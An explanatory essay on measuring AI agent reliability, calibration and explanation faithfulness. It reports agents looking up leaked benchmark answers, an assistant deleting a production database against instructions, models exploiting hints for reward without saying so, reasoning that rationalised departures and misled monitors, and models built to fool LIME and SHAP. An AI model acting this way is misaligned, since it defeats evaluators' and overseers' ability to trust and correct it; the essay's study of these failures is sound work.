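### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They avoid the word "trustworthiness" because it often also covers fairness, transparency and privacy. Each of their twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

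| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
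| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy when someone rephrases the task, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches how often the agent is right |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
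| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of T tasks several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2*p* − 1)².

For a single task with ten runs, it works out as follows:

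| Successes in 10 runs | *p* | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

The formula corrects a mistake that several readers noticed in an earlier version. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, explains that the earlier version scored a task 0 if its runs disagreed at all, so nine successes in ten counted the same as five.

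The corrected score describes only the runs that the tester observed, so with few runs, chance can still make an agent look more consistent than it is. A task with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An agent with an average success rate of *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)², so one that succeeds 95% of the time scores at least 0.81, while one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one isn't entirely independent, so it is most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

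The two action metrics show whether an agent reaches its results the same way each time. Suppose in one run the agent looks up an account, verifies the customer's identity and issues a refund, and in another it verifies the customer before looking up the account. The metric for the mix of actions scores 1, because both runs contain the same actions. The metric for their order scores 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three. If the bank's policy is to verify customers before looking up their accounts, the first run broke it, even though both runs ended in the right refund.

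Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when customers rephrase their requests scores 0.75, the same as an agent that drops from 8% to 6%.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety, by which they mean only how often an agent breaks constraints and how much harm this does. The safety score is

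1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

Replit's AI assistant once deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent that did this in 1% of its tasks and was otherwise safe would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate hard constraint, so a good average can't make up for violating it.

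The safety score still has the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, the same score as one that deletes the database once in every 100 tasks, and no bank would consider the two equivalent. It would be better to count severe violations separately.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and they used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The researchers used the airline part, but only 26 of its 50 tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

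They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, they made tools fail at random and changed the format of dates and other data.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended questions give an agent more ways to go wrong. Agents often failed on tasks they had completed in other runs. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. The least accurate model, which answered 12.9% of the questions correctly, tied for the highest consistency score.

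Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Agents took similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order. On GAIA, consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order.

Broken tools and changed formats had little effect on most models. Rewording the task caused more trouble, with scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. This is surprising, because a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" seems less disruptive than a tool that stops responding. Part of the reason may be that the technical faults were mild, and the researchers say they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

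On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer constraints than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. GPT-4o decided what counted as a violation, so these results share the weaknesses of other audits that rely on judge models.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all the newly added models were much more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. It had not tested Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released several models since then, so the results describe the field in the first half of 2026.

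The researchers also had to stop agents from cheating. In many cases, an agent had gone to a website that hosted the GAIA answers. For the final version of the study, the researchers blocked such sites and closed two other leaks. They used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark and turned off deliberate randomness in the models wherever they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

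### What an overall score hides

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has an overall reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows what went into that figure:

| | Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 |
| Predictability | 0.38 |
| Robustness | 0.98 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 |
| Compliance (not in the overall score) | 0.36 |

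The model failed about four tasks in five and broke at least one constraint in 64% of tasks. Its robustness score was almost perfect because difficult conditions hardly lowered its already very low accuracy. Its outcome consistency was 0.76, partly because it kept failing the same tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports an outcome consistency of only 0.80, although GPT-5.2 was nearly three times as accurate as the first model and broke a constraint in just 5% of tasks.

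A score from one kind of work may not apply to another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. If the bank uses the model both to answer customers and to research companies, it needs to measure each use separately.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on the scale used. Averaged over both benchmarks, the lowest-ranked model has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Reliability differs much less between the two models, but the lowest-ranked model is already much closer to the maximum for reliability than for accuracy. The highest-ranked model closes 70% of the gap between the lowest-ranked model and perfect accuracy, and 58% of the same gap for reliability. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by much less.

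An agent that improved until it never failed would automatically be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect. At 90% accuracy, it still matters whether the bank has agent A or agent B. How much this matters depends on who checks the work. A loan officer who reviews every draft can tolerate unpredictable mistakes that would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds overnight.

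### How far to trust a single answer

Consistency is measured over many runs, but a customer usually gets one answer. An Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. He bought the ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. He could not have known from the chatbot's average accuracy that this particular answer was wrong.

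A confidence figure might help, provided it means something. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose the early version of the bank's loan model, which was right about 920 of 1,000 borrowers, gave these levels of confidence in its decisions:

| Average confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
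|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60 | 55 | 92% | 37 points |
| 80% | 340 | 306 | 90% | 10 points |
| 98% | 600 | 559 | 93% | 5 points |

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the decisions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|,

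where n is the number of decisions in a group and N is the total. Here it is 0.06 × 0.367 + 0.34 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.048, or about 0.085. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the ECE from 1, so they would give this model a calibration score of 0.915.

The error depends on how the bank groups the decisions. If it put all 1,000 into one group, the average confidence would be 89.3% and the accuracy 92%, so the error would be only 0.027. Decisions where the model's confidence was too low would partly cancel out those where it was too high.

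This model also has a problem that the ECE doesn't measure. It is right about 92% of the time whether its confidence is 55% or 98%, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which decisions are wrong. Discrimination measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The loan model scores about 0.55, which is why the bank's rule of referring uncertain applications to a loan officer caught only five of the 80 mistakes.

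The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, but Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. They compare two agents that review computer code. One is 70% confident in every answer. The other is 95% confident when it is right and 30% confident when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, they score as follows:

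| | Always 70% confident | 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The second agent is far more useful, because a programmer can accept its confident answers and check the rest. The first agent has the lower calibration error, though Rabanser and colleagues describe the second as well calibrated too. Someone choosing by ECE alone would therefore pick the first agent, whose confidence doesn't help separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

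The Brier score also rewards accuracy. An agent that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.95, even though it can't tell its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability only by the Brier score, so a rise in their measure may only mean that the agent is right more often.

### Better calibration without better warnings

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has not kept up. The scores for Google's models on GAIA, from Princeton's *Provider* page for the company, are a clear example:

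| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The newer models estimate their overall success rate more accurately but are worse at identifying which questions they got wrong. One possible reason is that they no longer make the mistakes that were easy to detect. A model that gets half the questions wrong will fail many of them in obvious ways, such as not finding a web page, whereas a stronger model's remaining mistakes may look just like its correct answers.

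On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a low level. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 80.8% of the time, with a discrimination of 0.52. Every agent was overconfident. For most agents, setting aside the least confident answers hardly improved accuracy on the rest, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. These comparisons are also rough because they cover only 26 tasks.

### The Trust Score

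A person who doubts a model's own confidence can check its prediction against past cases instead. Jiang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2018 for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes. Their Trust Score is a ratio of two distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest class the model did *not* predict ÷ distance to the class it did predict.

The distances are between the new case and similar cases in the training data. A score above 1 means that the case is closer to the predicted class than to any other.

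Suppose the loan model predicts that three applicants will repay. The bank calculates how far each one is from the nearest past borrower who repaid and the nearest who defaulted, using a scale that combines facts such as income and debt:

| Applicant | Nearest who repaid | Nearest who defaulted | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Builder | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Diplomat | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |

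The teacher resembles people who repaid, so the data support the prediction. The builder is much closer to someone who defaulted, so a loan officer should review the case. The diplomat gets the same score as the teacher despite being unlike anyone in the bank's records, because the ratio doesn't reflect how large the two distances are.

According to de Bie and colleagues, later research found that the Trust Score tracks errors caused by distribution shift better than errors with other causes. Their own method, called RETRO, extends the idea to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. It works in four steps:

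1. Remove the 10% of training cases on which the model made its largest errors, since resembling a case that the model got wrong is no reason for confidence.
2. Find the remaining cases most similar to the new one, and calculate their average distance from it, d₁.
3. Calculate d₂, the difference between the model's prediction and the average true value for those neighbours.
4. Combine the two as R = −(0.5 d₁ + 0.5 d₂), and rescale the result to between 0 and 1 using the scores of the training cases.

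Suppose a model predicts that a borrower will take 30 months to repay. The most similar borrowers are at an average distance of 2 and took 24 months on average, so d₁ is 2, d₂ is 6 and R is −4. If the training cases scored between −10 and 0, the rescaled score is 0.6. The diplomat would score badly because d₁ would be very large. The bank must first put the two distances on comparable scales. If it measured repayment time in days instead of months, d₂ would be about 180 and d₁ would barely affect the score.

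The correlation between RETRO's scores and the size of the errors varied with the model and the data. The average for a dataset ranged from −0.31, for medical data on diabetes, to −0.66, for a retailer's store sales. In single experiments, the correlation ranged from almost 0 to −1. A bank would have to check how well the method works on its own loans before relying on it.

### Confidence in language models

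These methods don't transfer easily to a language model that writes a letter or carries out a task. Such outputs don't fall into a few classes, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two tasks, and the bank can't see the training data of a model it rents. Rabanser and colleagues mention several alternatives:

- **Self-assessment.** The user asks the model how confident it is.
- **A judge model.** Another model reads the record of the task and estimates whether it succeeded.
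- **A trained predictor.** A developer trains a separate model on records of past successes and failures.
- **Internal signals.** A developer looks at the probabilities the model gave to each word, or at the activity inside it.

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent the full record of what it had done and asked it to assess itself with a number from 0 to 100. They call self-assessment the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces, which usually hide the internal signals. That seems too strong, because the bank could also pay for a judge model, and their only objection to judges is the added cost and delay. But they are right that self-assessment is what most users can realistically get, so it makes sense to measure how good it is.

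The bank could also run a task ten times and see how often the answers agree. This would reveal agent B's random failures, but it could make agent A look more reliable than it is, because agent A fails on joint accounts every time and might give the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

### Calibrated but not acting as intended

Even perfect calibration wouldn't show that a model acts as intended. The early loan model was right about 95.6% of the majority borrowers and 77.5% of the minority borrowers. If its confidence had matched those rates exactly, its calibration error would have been zero, both overall and within each group, but it would still have declined a quarter of the minority borrowers who would have repaid. Rabanser and colleagues likewise warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share.

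An accurate model can be badly calibrated. If a model is right 99% of the time but always states a confidence of 60%, its calibration error is 0.39. A bank that refers every decision with a confidence below 70% to its staff would have them check every decision, even though almost all are right. The bank could fix this by measuring the model's accuracy and ignoring its stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 has a mild form of this problem on GAIA, where it was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

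A model's confidence refers to a particular outcome, usually that an answer is correct or a task is complete. A model may correctly estimate a 95% chance that its letter answers a bank customer's question, even though the letter also reveals another customer's balance. If the bank wants a warning of such disclosures, it has to ask the model how likely the letter is to disclose someone else's details, and then have staff check a sample of letters to find out whether these estimates are calibrated.

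## Can an explanation show that a model acts as intended?

A bank can know how often its loan model is right, and how well the model's confidence warns of mistakes, without knowing why the model declines people. The reasons matter because the bank wants ethnicity to have no influence on its decisions. Reading an explanation of a decision seems the most direct way to check this. The argument for doing so is:

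1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that really produced the output.
2. It covers the features that the intention concerns.
3. The reader knows what proper reasoning for the task looks like.
4. Therefore, the reader can judge whether the model acted as intended.

The premises resemble Jacovi and colleagues' conditions for intrinsic trust, which is trust in how a model reasons. Even if all three are true, the conclusion covers only one decision. The model could decline one applicant for a good reason and the next for a bad one, so the bank needs explanations for a representative sample of decisions, or an explanation of the whole model.

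Premise 1 is hard to check because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find language models' explanations of themselves convincing, but that it is unclear whether those explanations are accurate. Suppose the loan model declines an applicant because of their neighbourhood, and a separate explanation method lists a short credit history as the main reason. A loan officer would find this reason sensible and approve of it, even though it was not why the model declined the applicant.

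Premise 2 can fail even when an explanation is accurate. Longo and colleagues describe a model that labels a photograph of a 20-year-old "young adult". A map of the parts of the photograph that mattered to the label highlights the teeth, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to their whiteness or to the smile. Similarly, an explanation of a loan decision may list "postcode" without showing whether the model used it as a clue to house prices or to ethnicity, and the bank objects only to the second use.

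Premise 3 depends on the reader's expertise, and sometimes nobody knows what proper reasoning looks like. If a loan model gives lower scores to people who shop late at night, even a credit expert may be unable to tell whether late-night shopping is a real sign of financial trouble or a coincidence in the data.

### How researchers score explanations

There is no gold standard for a good explanation, according to Longo and colleagues. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence that their method worked, and only a fifth tested it with users. The review lists 12 properties that researchers should evaluate. The qualities that bear most directly on the argument above are:

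| Quality | Meaning | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation describes what really produced the output | Whether removing the listed features changes the output, or how often a simpler stand-in model agrees with the original |
| Completeness | The explanation leaves out nothing important | Whether the listed features alone reproduce the output |
| Stability | Similar cases get similar explanations | How much the explanation changes after a tiny change to the input |
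| Simplicity | A person can take the explanation in | Number of features with a non-zero weight |
| Plausibility | The explanation makes sense to its reader | Ratings from people, or agreement with experts' reasons |

Researchers don't always use these labels the same way. *EXCODER* (2026), for example, counts both removing features and keeping only those features as tests of completeness.

Suppose the loan model estimates that an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, and the explanation lists the applicant's debt ratio and late payments as the main reasons. In a deletion test, a tester replaces those two facts with average values, and the estimate rises to 78%. Replacing two other facts instead raises it only to 47%, which supports the explanation. The tester then keeps the applicant's debt ratio and late payments and replaces everything else. If the estimate stays near 45%, the explanation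 includes most of what mattered.

Tests that delete a feature by replacing it with an average value can mislead. An applicant with a mix of real and average values may be unlike any real person, so the model's output may reflect how it handles strange cases. Features can also stand in for each other. If the model can use either the neighbourhood or local house prices, deleting either one alone changes little, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

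The qualities can also conflict. If the model gives two nearly identical applicants very different estimates, a faithful explanation has to differ between them, and a stable one would hide the fault. A list of three reasons is simple, but it's incomplete if the decision depended on 40 facts. A high plausibility score may even be a bad sign, since a discriminatory model is harder to catch when its explanation is plausible.

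### A stand-in that agrees on 95% of applicants

One popular way to explain a whole model is to fit a simpler model to its decisions and interpret that instead. Researchers score the simpler model by its fidelity, the share of new cases on which it agrees with the original.

Suppose the bank's stand-in is a short rule: approve anyone with a debt ratio below 40% and at most two late payments. On 1,000 new applicants, the rule and the loan model agree 950 times. The bank might conclude that its model more or less follows the rule, which doesn't mention ethnicity. But the disagreements are not spread evenly:

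| | Majority group | Minority group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Same decision | 800 | 150 | 950 |
| Rule approves, model declines | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement | 100% | 75% | 95% |

The stand-in describes the model perfectly except for the behaviour the bank most needs to know about. The smaller the group, the less these errors lower the stand-in's score. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a stand-in could be wrong about every one of them and still score 98%.

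The bank can protect itself by calculating agreement for each ethnic group and by reading through the 50 disagreements, where something outside the rule changed the decision. The first check requires data on ethnicity, and the second works only if a reader notices what the 50 people have in common.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model follows the rule. If the applicants with high debt ratios in the sample were exactly those from certain neighbourhoods, a model that declined people by neighbourhood would make the same decisions as a rule that declined them by debt ratio. The two would still differ on some new applicants, such as someone from one of those neighbourhoods with a low debt ratio.

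### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Several well-known experiments have shown that popular explanation methods can fail badly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They used two tests:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroys what the model has learned, so a useful map should change.
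- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model until it had memorised over 95% of them. The new model could do no better than guess on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained model.

GradCAM passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the random-weights test, since their maps stayed the same however much of the model the researchers randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bone on an X-ray could easily persuade a doctor that the model had relied on the right part of the image, even though a model with random weights would have produced the same outline.

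Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers. But the map also shows whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and that information became unrelated to the original map almost immediately. Someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the tester randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The task plausibly matters because, in a photograph of a single bird, maps from very different models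 may all highlight the bird.

Researchers still use the random-weights test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check the maps of a new image model. The test is best treated as a minimum requirement. If a method passes, its maps depend on the model, but they may still be wrong about which features mattered.

### Models built to look innocent

The methods in the 2018 study failed by accident. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can make an explanation fail on purpose. LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining single decisions by any model. LIME works like this:

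1. Make many altered copies of the case by randomly changing its features.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum that imitates the model on those copies, and report its weights as the explanation.

If f is the model, g the weighted sum and x′ an altered copy of the case x, the method chooses the g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g),

where π(x′) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights. SHAP has a similar objective but derives its weights from game theory.

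LIME and SHAP can be fooled because they test a model on randomly altered copies of a case. The copies describe people who don't look real, and a developer can train a detector to recognise them. The model then discriminates when a case looks real and decides by some harmless feature when it looks like an altered copy. The explanations therefore mostly show the harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues built models that decided only by race or gender and hid them in this way. The table shows how often the attack replaced race or gender with something else as the most important feature:

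| Data | What the model really used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to fool LIME went on discriminating in every real case. Those built to fool SHAP matched the openly discriminatory model in only 75% to 91% of cases. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule used two features, with success rates of 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend both methods.

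The attack matters to a bank that buys its model, because the seller may want to hide a fault. These models discriminate whenever a case looks real, so the bank could probably expose one by submitting two realistic applications that differ only in gender. Such a test of behaviour works better here than an explanation, although a seller who knew which pairs the bank would use could train the model to recognise those too.

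### Faults that nobody is looking for

Explanations would be most valuable if they revealed problems that nobody had thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether they do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added an irrelevant signal to all the training images of one class. The signal was a striped pattern, a blurred background, or a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. They called a model flawed if adding the signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

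When the researchers knew about the tag and chose X-rays that contained it, the maps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. The methods were poor at revealing the blur. They also produced false alarms, because maps for normal models often highlighted the tag too.

The harder test used X-rays without the tag, which may be the only ones that someone unaware of the problem looks at. For three of the four map methods, the maps of the flawed and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps differed. But a hospital with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. In a study with 200 people, participants who had received no warning about the signals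 didn't clearly reject the flawed model with any of the explanations.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each irrelevant signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model was flawed. On simple images of shapes, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with maps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training images.

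This shows that the explanations contain the information, but not that the bank could use it. The classifier had been trained on explanations from 70 models with the same flaw, and nobody can supply such explanations for a flaw they haven't thought of.

### The reasoning text of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text seems to explain the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the reasoning as faithful if information in the request must pass through it to reach the answer. If the model can also use the request directly, its reasoning may look sensible without describing how the model reached its answer.

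Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning had led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

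Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and similar hints, each of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them according to one judge model, and in 82.6% according to a keyword search backed up by three other judges. The results for some models depended heavily on the method:

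| Model | One judge | Keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's score is almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. So there is no single rate at which a model's reasoning is faithful. The type of hint also matters. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had given the same answer before.

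People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. The bank's letter to a customer is therefore a poor record of why the model wrote it.

Some switches in hint tests may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same request. If a switch is due to chance, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint isn't unfaithful. Young turned off deliberate randomness, which should reduce this problem.

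Even when the reasoning contributes to the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of small models' reasoning changed the chance of reaching the final answer, by stopping the models after each step and letting them finish 50 times from there. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the setup made no difference, while a very similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but far from perfectly.

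*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) tested how closely models stick to a source they are given, and found that the reasoning often made a departure look responsible. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's cases with opposing sources, the model produced an argument that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful to the task in 81.3% of cases. The paper warns that a monitor without the original instruction would see nothing wrong with Claude's reasoning. Premise 3 fails here because the reader can't recognise proper reasoning without knowing the task.

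### Incomplete reasoning can still expose a fault

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text can help reveal misbehaviour even if it doesn't exactly mirror the model's internal process. Du and colleagues cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can pick option B because of a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to plan a long series of actions.

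The text is more useful for detecting bias in the model than for ruling it out in a particular decision. Suppose ethnicity influences 100 of a language model's 1,000 loan decisions, and the written reasoning mentions this influence in 40 of those 100 and in none of the other 900. Those 40 cases are more than enough to show the bank that something is wrong. But ethnicity also influenced 60 of the remaining 960 decisions, so if the reasoning for a particular decision mentions no such influence, the chance that there was one falls only from 10% to about 6%.

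A bank that read the reasoning behind ten affected decisions would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one mention of the fault, if the mentions are independent. If the model mentioned the fault only 2% of the time, as with the models that had learned to exploit hints, the chance would be 18%. Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to discover a common fault that the model tends to mention, but finding no mention is weak evidence that the model has no fault.

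In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning revealed its early doubts about publishing the harmful package but also misled an automated monitor.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, though a bank that rents its model usually can't. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small classifiers trained on this activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint, and they did so as well as a monitor that read the whole text. After the model had finished its reasoning, the probes did better than the monitor.

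The evidence for explanations in general is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

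If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. On questions about people's incomes, changing someone's race or sex did not make misleading explanations more common, so there was no sign that the models were particularly likely to conceal how they used those features.

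However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The swap showed that gender had affected the choice, even though the stated principle was neutral.

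### Models that are interpretable by design

Some researchers conclude that people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Slack and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations added after training are unreliable because they may not be faithful to the model. A short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, avoids this problem because the same questions produce the decision and explain it, so Premise 1 is automatically true.

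The case is strongest for data that fit in a table, such as loan applications. Longo and colleagues note that some scholars think opaque models perform only slightly better than traditional ones, though others dispute this. Suppose a tree with 12 questions is right about 915 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers, and the opaque model is right about 920. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the test, so the bank would lose little accuracy by choosing the tree. But if the tree needed 400 questions to reach that accuracy, it would be too large for anyone to understand. Longo and colleagues say that keeping trees both small and accurate is still an open problem.

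A readable model can still violate the bank's intentions. If one of the 12 questions asks for the postcode, the loan officer can see that, but can't tell from the tree how closely postcode correlates with ethnicity. Slack and colleagues cite research showing that such correlations make bias hard to detect even in a completely transparent model. The bank would still need to compare decline rates between groups.

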